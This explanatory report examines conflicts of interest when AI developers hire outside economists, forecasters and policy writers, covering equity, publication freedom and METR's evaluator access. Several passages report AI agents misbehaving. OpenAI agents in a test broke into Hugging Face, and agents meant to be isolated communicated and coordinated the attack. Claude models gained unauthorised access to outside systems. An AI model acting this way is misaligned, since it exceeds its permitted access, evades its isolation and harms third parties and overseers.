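# Independent AI researchers and forecasters hired by AI developers, and the conflicts of interest that follow

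## Who is hired, and on what terms

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since the early 2020s, these companies have hired, besides engineers, economists, philosophers, policy writers and AI forecasters who became known for assessing AI from outside the companies. Governments and newspapers had consulted many of them as experts whom no AI company was paying. Once hired, they are paid by one of the companies they are expected to assess.

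AI developers' hiring of independent researchers grew quickly in 2026. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article, reported that AI firms under public and political pressure had begun recruiting from philosophy, economics and public policy departments, and that Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economics professors since May. All three kept their university posts and went on leave.

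### Researchers, forecasters and the jobs they take

An independent researcher here means someone who studies AI or AI policy and whose income and right to publish do not depend on an AI developer. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, fitted this description until 2026. He worked on financial crises before turning to the economics of AI in 2015 (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*).

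A forecaster is someone who publishes dated predictions about AI that others can later check. Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case among the people developers have hired. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* set out year by year what he expected to happen. Many economists make looser statements that sound like forecasts. Korinek told Cole that if AI research became fully automatic, explosive economic growth might follow within as little as three years. Because he gave no starting date, nobody can show that he was wrong until the automation has happened.

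The jobs divide into policy roles and research roles. People in policy roles work on which laws a company supports, what rules it sets for itself, and how it puts its case to governments. People in research roles produce findings, which may or may not suit the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser known for his newsletter on AI policy, took a policy role when he joined OpenAI in June 2026. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he leads a new team called Strategic Futures and works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago took a research role. He writes that he joined Google DeepMind to develop a research programme on the economics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area).

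Jobs with research titles can also involve policy. When Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI economist in January 2026, it asked for expertise in fields such as economic modelling or forecasting and listed experience of working with policymakers as an advantage (Business Today, 2026). Tiku describes the three new economists' work as research meant for decision-makers in government and business.

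### Independence has three parts

A researcher can be independent in some respects and not in others, so it is more useful to ask separately who pays them, who can stop publication, and who controls their access to a developer's unreleased models, data, plans and decisions.

In 2025, for example, Anthropic put Korinek on its new Economic Advisory Council, a panel of ten economists who were to guide its research and comment on its assessments of AI's economic effects. He took no payment, to protect his independence as a researcher, according to Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*. His university remained his employer, but Anthropic chose which of its unpublished work, if any, to show him.

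Publicly funded researchers also depend on developers for access. The UK has founded an AI Economics Institute under the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that more than thirty firms have agreed to give the institute data on AI in their workplaces, and that the institute has a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. No developer employs the institute's economists, but they still need developers' cooperation to learn what only developers know.

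### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, defined it in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993) as a set of conditions under which someone's professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). He gives a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of primary interests, and financial gain as an example of a secondary one.

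In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised Thompson's definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary one. The important change is from a tendency to a risk, because Thompson's wording could be read to mean that the influence usually happens. Under the committee's definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anybody.

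For an AI researcher or forecaster, the primary interest is the accuracy of what they tell the public. The secondary interests the committee lists include salary, shares, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. The committee explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than the others. It considers most secondary interests legitimate within limits, but objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

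A person is biased if an interest distorts their judgment, even if they are unaware of it, but dishonest only if they say something they know to be false or misleading. An economist at an AI developer has a conflict of interest from the first day of work, but may never be biased or dishonest. Lemmens and Singer (1998), in *Conflict of interest in research, education and patient care*, hold that there is nothing inherently unethical in having a conflict of interest.

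People in this position commonly say that others should judge their work without regard to their employer. The National Academies committee answers that most people affected by a professional judgment cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This applies especially to forecasts. Anyone can score a prediction about 2030 in 2031, but a legislature that wants to act on it has to decide years earlier, when it has little to go on except the argument and the person making it.

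Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee first asks how likely undue influence is, which depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It then asks how much harm could follow, given the value of the primary interest, how many people the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to others. Economists who model AI have a lot of discretion. The committee observes that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but economists have no settled method for modelling an economy in which machines can do most work, so a great deal depends on the assumptions the modeller picks.

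A conflict of commitment, unlike a conflict of interest, is about time. Columbia University's *Conflict of Commitment* defines it as competing demands on a staff member's time and energy that interfere with their duties to the university. Unpaid leave solves this problem but leaves the conflict of interest in place, so readers of a professor's papers have as much reason as before to ask about the professor's outside work. The university has little reason to ask, because a professor on leave owes it no teaching. The University of Iowa, for instance, states that its rules on conflict of commitment do not require faculty to disclose outside activities during an unpaid leave of absence.

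### The arrangements

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary staff job. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, was running his education company, Eureka Labs, and had no university post to return to when he announced on 19 May 2026 that he had joined Anthropic. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic to Lead Claude-Assisted Pre-Training Research* (2026) reports that he works on pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, and is starting a group that uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to speed up that work.

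Academics usually take leave from their universities. Imas is on leave from the University of Chicago while he works for Google DeepMind, so he has a secure post to return to if he falls out with the company. This protection weakens if he comes to prefer staying at DeepMind.

Some people take the staff job and keep an outside title. Korinek is on leave from Virginia, yet in September 2026 Cole described him as both heading research on transformative AI at Anthropic and serving as faculty co-director of the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. The slides for his Bank of England keynote in June, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), list the university, the initiative and the Anthropic Institute together, and carry a notice that the views are his own and rest on research done at Virginia. An audience that knows him as a professor may not realise that he also works for Anthropic.

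A seat on an oversight body is not a staff job. In July 2026, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust that oversees Anthropic (Äripäev, *Endine Föderaalreservi juht liitus Anthropicu järelevalvekoguga*, 2026).

Paid consultants work on even looser terms. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network to recruit outside experts who look for dangerous or faulty behaviour in its models. It pays them by the project and warned applicants that non-disclosure agreements often cover the work, so even a part-time consultant may be unable to discuss a project publicly. In medicine, the National Academies committee said that a research contract generally carries less risk than an unchecked consulting deal if a university has checked the contract for data access, sponsor review and publication rights.

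An outside evaluator tests a developer's models without working for the developer. METR, a nonprofit in California, does this for several companies and takes no fee for the work, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. METR disclosed that it wrote its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. It said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

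### The Anthropic Institute

Several of these hires belong to the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank that Anthropic founded in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark, who took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. It merged three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the staff at about 30.

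Clark's group also planned new teams, including one to forecast AI progress. That puts the Institute in direct competition with outside forecasters, none of whom has its advantage of knowing the results of Anthropic's unreleased models. It also means that Anthropic will publish predictions about the pace of a technology it sells.

The founding hires were Korinek, Matt Botvinick and Zoë Hitzig. Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and a former research director at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Hitzig previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and her job is to connect the economic research to model training.

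In its announcement, Anthropic separated the Institute from its Public Policy team, which works on matters where the company already "has defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and infrastructure investment. The Institute is supposed to report candidly what the company learns as it builds its systems. Its findings will also inform how the company acts, so the separation between research and policy is deliberately incomplete. The announcement contains no rule about who approves the Institute's publications or what happens when a finding hurts the business, so for now the Institute's candour depends on the word of Anthropic's management, including Clark.

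### The main hires, 2022 to 2026

Reports differ on when Korinek started. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that he was joining, and Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* reported it that month, but Tiku counts him among the professors hired since May. Both can be true if he accepted in March and began work later in the spring. He was using the Anthropic affiliation by June, and in July Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, gave his title as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. An undated UVA Darden profile lists the advisory council as his only tie to Anthropic.

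Imas's date comes from Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026). The best available date for Chad Jones, the Stanford economist, is Tiku's "since May."

| Person | Earlier post | Developer | Date | Role | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecaster; researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk | OpenAI | 2022 (left 2024) | Governance research and forecasting | Staff job |
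| Ronnie Chatterji | Professor, Duke | OpenAI | 2024 | Chief economist | On leave |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Anthropic | November 2025 | Claude's character and written principles | Staff job |
| Anton Korinek | Professor, Virginia | Anthropic | Announced March 2026; in post by June | Research on transformative AI | On leave, outside title kept |
| Matt Botvinick | Resident fellow, Yale Law School | Anthropic | Announced March 2026 | AI and the rule of law | Staff job |
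| Alex Imas | Professor, Chicago | Google DeepMind | Announced 8 May 2026 | Director of AGI Economics | On leave |
| Andrej Karpathy | Founder, Eureka Labs | Anthropic | Announced 19 May 2026 | Pre-training research | Staff job |
| Chad Jones | Professor, Stanford | Anthropic | May to July 2026 | Economic research | On leave |
| Dean Ball | Policy writer; former White House adviser | OpenAI | Announced June 2026 | Head of Strategic Futures (policy) | Staff job |
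| Jacob Tsimerman | Professor of mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | Safety division | On leave |
| Ben Bernanke | Former Federal Reserve chair | Anthropic | July 2026 | Member of its trust | Oversight seat |

The people in the table represent different kinds of loss to outside debate. Tsimerman had made his name in mathematics and announced his move minutes after winning the field's top prize. Karpathy had already worked for one developer and was better known for building AI than for assessing it. Kokotajlo, Carlsmith, Korinek, Jones, Imas and Ball are the central cases, because other people used their published judgments about AI to form their own.

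Most news about AI hiring is about people moving between developers, not independent researchers joining them. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, said he would join Anthropic. Euronext carried a report on Google's losses from the departures, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the money to be made when Anthropic and OpenAI go public could explain them. Shazeer and Jumper already worked for a developer, so the public did not lose an independent judge when they left. Hitzig's move from OpenAI to the Anthropic Institute is more like theirs than like Korinek's case, so the table leaves her out.

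## Why developers hire outsiders and why outsiders accept

When OpenAI hired Dean Ball, Chris Lehane's Global Affairs group already handled its lobbying. In a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said his own team would do different work. It will look six to twelve months ahead, work with the technical staff on how the models' abilities are developing, and help senior leaders settle the company's policy on frontier AI.

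### What developers gain

Developers now need some knowledge that engineers lack. Ball's team covers catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, relations between developers and governments, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He announced his move in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he told would-be colleagues that they needed no expertise in machine learning or AI policy. Anthropic hired the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to help with the document that sets out Claude's character. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how advanced AI might escape human control.

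Developers also want early warning of how their own products will affect them and everyone else. When Ball gave his interview, OpenAI's public timeline included an AI "research intern" within three months and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A company that believes its own timeline has to plan for both, and forecasters and policy writers are used to thinking about such developments before they happen. Their advice is worth paying for even if the company never publishes it, and it is worth more if they are frank. A developer can therefore want a forecaster to be frank in private but lose money if the forecaster says the same things publicly.

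Another gain is standing with governments. Ball was the main author of the White House's AI Action Plan, and Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* points out that few AI companies employ anyone who helped design the US government's AI strategy from the inside. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku about a friend on Capitol Hill who claimed that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. If this one person's secondhand impression is right, both the expert and the developer gain an audience in Congress when the expert joins.

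The public is harder to win over. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. On the same day Google reported that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. Anthropic began an advertising campaign that month about the hard questions AI raises, with a commercial that opens on a burning house. A company trying to win over the public benefits from hiring respected economists, whatever they find.

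Academic hires are useful to developers partly because, as Tiku puts it, they keep some of the authority of an outside expert. Chad Jones, the Stanford economist who joined Anthropic, was a member of a new Federal Reserve task force on AI by July. Anthropic said that he serves on it as an independent expert. He works for Anthropic but does not represent it there. Carlsmith, who saw the same effect as an employee, worried that people would read his move as a stronger endorsement of Anthropic than he meant, and he wrote a long essay partly to prevent this.

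This authority probably fades as the audience stops thinking of the critic as an outsider, so a developer that hires a trusted critic gets the most credibility from the hire at the start. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he hoped to be more effective outside because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry.

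The companies cite the public's need for information. Google's spokesperson told Tiku that society needs more research and data, and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute has said that Anthropic's research produces better data for the world even when the findings are bad for AI. Both statements may be true even if the companies also want the credibility, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counts.

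### What the new employees gain

According to Tiku, a leading developer can offer a professor data that outsiders cannot get, immense computing resources, work on what the companies present as the world's most urgent problem, better pay, and possibly stock options in a trillion-dollar company. Academic salaries are moderate compared with those in other elite jobs, so the difference in pay can be very large.

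Ball and Carlsmith do not give money as a reason, but one would expect that whether or not it mattered to them. Carlsmith does discuss money as a danger, and says he will try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay asked why he was taking shares at all.

Colleagues matter to both Ball and Carlsmith. Ball thinks OpenAI's concentration of talent rivals that of any company. Carlsmith wanted to work near the people most likely to apply the best methods of AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

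Outsiders accept mainly for access and influence. Ball had built his newsletter on the idea that AI developers are a new kind of institution, and he came to think that they would shape or even make some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He writes that all this is "hopelessly abstract" from outside a developer. He had been considering joining one for a few months when OpenAI approached him.

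Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, thinks that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, and that the idea is plausible enough to be worth testing. He had written about AI developers from a distance for years and expected to learn a great deal from seeing one up close, even if he did not stay.

### The argument for joining

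Put together, the two men's reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. The decisions that matter most about advanced AI are made inside developers.
2. Nobody can understand those decisions properly from outside.
3. One well-placed person inside can change them.
4. What that person achieves inside is worth more than what public debate loses.

If all four premises hold, the person should join. Neither Ball nor Carlsmith sets the argument out this way. Ball relies mostly on where decisions are made and how little outsiders can see, while Carlsmith spends more time on whether his own work would do good. Each premise can also hold for one person and fail for another. Ball, for example, says he could not advance his ideas any further without joining, but he attributes this to his particular career and does not think good AI policy work is impossible elsewhere.

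### Where the decisions are made

Many AI rules take effect when a company releases a model to the public, but Ball expects the most consequential choices to come earlier, when the company decides how to use a new model internally and how much of its research to hand over to it. An incident in July 2026 supports his view. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an internal research model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

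But governments also make important decisions, and officials with the right powers can quickly overrule a developer. Ball himself complained in the June interview that US officials had imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, and that he had used Anthropic's model Fable only briefly before a government ban ended his access. He also pointed to the transparency rules in new state laws, such as California's SB 53.

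Carlsmith most wants governments and companies to agree on enforceable limits, so that nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people understand much better how to do it safely. No single developer can make that decision. He accepts that there is a case for working towards it from outside, because companies have strong incentives to resist limits on themselves. He answers that developers can help bring the limits about, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But he adds in a footnote that he is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing such things at a serious cost to its business, which considerably weakens his answer. The premise is therefore strong for decisions about how a company uses its unreleased models, but much weaker for decisions about industry-wide limits.

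### What can be seen from outside

Most of what outsiders know about the newest models is what developers choose to tell them, which makes it much harder to judge how dangerous a model is or how soon the next one will arrive.

Lacking access to a developer's internal data is less of a handicap for someone studying jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT. But when policymakers approached her at an AI summit in India in February, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with a chatbot would give them only some of the information they needed. Usage data, she told Tiku, cannot show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. That requires watching the worker's employer redesign its workflow. The employer holds that evidence, and an AI developer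 has no special access to it.

Mishkin also thinks that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every job is automated and give too little attention to other effects, such as worse working conditions or companies using AI to justify restructuring. If she is right, an economist who joins a developer may gain data but study a narrower range of questions. The UK's AI Economics Institute, which has data from employers, is probably better able than any developer to study those other effects. So access to inside knowledge is a better reason for Ball or Carlsmith to join a developer than for the economists Korinek, Imas and Jones, unless the economists want to study the pace of AI research itself.

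### Access without employment

Even where inside knowledge is essential, employment is not the only way to get it. METR, the outside evaluator, showed this twice in 2026.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days there over three visits, working from more than 70,000 messages that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, neither of which anyone could have established from public material.

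OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

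They also disclosed a pressure unrelated to money. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a conflict of interest by the National Academies committee's definition, even though the investigators were not on OpenAI's payroll.

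A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and legislation to compel companies that refuse. Companies can currently refuse, and Platformer noted that OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily.

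Anthropic's terms were looser. In September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let its own employees share confidential information with the investigators, for eight weeks at first. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees may publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can ask them to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

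METR is so far the only organisation with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the bottom, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without permission. METR, at the top, can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove its inspectors.

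METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then issued an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did that work under an older agreement, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information.

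METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own contribution explained much of the increase. It based this on about eleven weeks of internal data and staff interviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about the estimate. Previously, a policy writer or forecaster would have had to work at Anthropic to learn this.

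The claim that one must join a developer to understand it is therefore weaker than it was in June 2026, when Ball announced his move, but it is still partly true. Six people at one nonprofit have this access at one company. OpenAI has promised something similar, but an individual writer like Ball could not have obtained it by asking. METR's staff can find out what Anthropic is doing and tell the public, but they have no part in deciding what it does next.

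### What one person can change

That leaves influence as the main thing only employees have, and OpenAI's record here is discouraging. Brundage led its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence. His job had once included safety testing and current questions of AI governance, but by the end it covered only AGI. When he left, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams, with the economists going to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Around half of the company's safety-focused staff had already left by August of that year.

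A month before Brundage left, OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team too. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

These are two cases, both at OpenAI, but they show that such a team lasts only as long as management wants it. They do not prove that the teams achieved nothing, since staff who move to other departments take their ideas with them, and nobody outside can know what OpenAI would have done without the teams. Ball's team is small and reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Ball mentions working closely with the technical staff, lawyers and executives, but no power to delay a release or overrule anyone.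 If the executives lose interest in his advice, he has no formal way to make them listen.

Brundage still recommended working at OpenAI, provided that people take seriously how their actions and statements shape its culture. His recommendation carries some weight because his team had just been disbanded and he had said that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready for AGI. He was not wholly disinterested, though, because OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work. He had not decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

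Carlsmith's influence is more concrete, since he helps write a document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude. He raises the main objection himself, that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving the text would not help much. He has some sympathy with this but replies that even an obedient model could do catastrophic harm if its instructions were flawed, that the text and the methods of getting a model to follow it affect each other, and that the text also matters for other risks, such as people using AI to seize power. Together these reasons make the work worth trying, but they do not show how much one author can achieve.

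An employee can also threaten to leave. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned from the White House, if he had still worked there, when the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", because that crossed one of the red lines he had set in a letter to himself. He was tempted to write a similar letter before starting at OpenAI. Carlsmith says he will see it as a strong reason to leave if he cannot do roughly the public writing he wants to do. The threat works best when the departure would embarrass the company, so it is more effective from a well-known outsider than from an ordinary employee. An employee can carry it out only once, and then loses whatever influence the job gave.

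Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic, his employer, should drop out of the race to build advanced AI even if its competitors do not, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### What public debate loses

Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and work, expects the economists at Anthropic and Google to push their employers to release more data. She also told Tiku that the public will lose something if these economists cannot speak freely, because only a limited number of experts understand the technology and have the trust of both the public and other experts. The size of that loss depends a good deal on the terms of each job.

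Ball made freedom to write a condition of joining OpenAI. Nobody there approves or edits his newsletter, his X account or his forthcoming book, though he expects to stay silent on some matters, such as lawsuits and unreleased products. He has kept publishing. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which began as a lecture at Harvard, discusses how people can keep control of their institutions as AI grows more capable. OpenAI published it on its website with a note that the views were his.

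Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. His essay on joining contains several statements against interest, which would harm the speaker or the employer if people believed them, and few outside critics have said anything harsher. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at ten per cent or more, thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, and believes a wiser world would not yet allow any company to try to build superintelligence.

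The loss is smaller than it would be if either man had gone quiet, but a researcher who remains free to speak can still lose some of his readers' trust. Carlsmith's old team at Open Philanthropy aimed to write for a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff but could follow the reasoning and say where it went wrong. He can keep writing for that reader from Anthropic, but the reader now has one more reason to distrust him. He admits that people will receive his views differently, and that this may discourage him from speaking on some subjects.

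Comparing the gain with the loss also requires knowing what the person would otherwise have done. Carlsmith says that much of his doubt about the move concerns whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but that he will not explain his thinking on that point. One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. Another thought Carlsmith simply weighed the objections and replies differently. Readers cannot settle this because he does not share how he compared the move with his alternatives. He also made that comparison while he stood to gain a job from one of the answers.

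### The argument that joining does harm

Some critics think that even a safety researcher with real influence makes things worse by joining an AI developer. Remmelt Ellen, who had made this case by the summer of 2024, gives four reasons in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. First, safety methods cannot catch up while other engineers at the same company keep making the models more complex. Second, work on inspecting and steering models also makes them easier to sell, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. Third, competition changes companies, so managers may order a safety researcher to do other work. Fourth, a visible safety effort helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

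A representative of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI developers, replied that such a job can be the best career step for some people, even if it isn't in safety. Another commenter gave the more common reply, that if a careful person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the company will use its safety team for publicity anyway. The commenter added that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so someone who keeps warning of danger shifts what the whole company believes.

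Ellen answers that this argument treats the choice as one person's, when many people are making it at once. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. Ellen would accept less talented people filling the posts in exchange.

Carlsmith considers the broader objection that Anthropic itself is bad for the world because it speeds up the race between developers. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he would feel worse about the AI industry without it. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. By default, he writes, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but can outweigh that effect if their own work pushes the other way. A critic replied that he had ignored the option of openly opposing such companies,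 for example by working for an international treaty.

The argument that someone worse would otherwise take the job is stronger for an ordinary research post than for people developers hire for their names. OpenAI could have found another capable head of Strategic Futures, but not another main author of the White House's AI plan with Ball's readership. If he had refused, OpenAI would have gone without whatever credibility he brings and any good he does because its executives listen to him in particular. A well-known outsider who accepts can therefore do more good or more harm than an ordinary hire, depending largely on whether the executives take the advice or only enjoy the association.

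## Equity, salary and colleagues as sources of bias

Pay and colleagues may change the advice people give after they join a developer, though the case for joining assumes that it will stay the same. Developers pay much of their staff's income in equity (shares in the company or options to buy them), so an employee who tells the company to slow down may be arguing against their own financial interest.

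### How equity works

Employees first receive equity as a grant, which may consist of options or restricted stock units. An option gives the employee the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance, so it pays off only if the shares rise above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, and it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

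Most of Anthropic's stock units vest, meaning employees earn them, over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The units also carried a condition that only a public offering could meet, so before November 2026 even long-serving employees did not own the underlying shares.

Anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested. On a four-year schedule, Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, would have to stay until November 2029 to collect all of his first grant. Departing staff can also lose their options after 90 days unless they can find the cash to buy the shares, according to a speaker on *beyond one size fits all for startup employee options*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. Some exit agreements have put even vested equity at risk. Resigning in protest can therefore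 be expensive, especially for a recent recruit with most of a grant still to vest.

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares have no market price, so staff value their holdings by what investors paid in the latest funding round. NPR (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's at $852 billion in March. Staff usually can't turn this paper value into cash until the company arranges for investors to buy their shares. Walker (2025), in *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse*, warned that high AI valuations tempt people to trade real salary for notional equity.

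OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, according to *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, its valuation depends on what investors will accept. OpenAI wanted at least $1.4 trillion in September but was asking for $1.25 trillion by 1 December, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The hoped-for value of its staff's holdings therefore fell by more than a tenth in negotiations that most of them had no part in.

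### What a public listing changes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, its issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Including shares that staff and others could still receive, the total was about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

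Anthropic staff can now check the company's share price every day, and it has moved a great deal. The shares touched $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On 4 December they closed at $126.00, which values the company at about $1.66 trillion, as *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reported. A holding worth $2 million at the offer price was therefore worth about $1.78 million at the low and $3.04 million nine days later.

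Most staff can do little about these swings yet. Shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which they may not sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, although other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists later release dates, several of which depend on when the company publishes its results. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The conflict is probably sharpest during these months, because staff cannot spread their money across other investments even if they want to.

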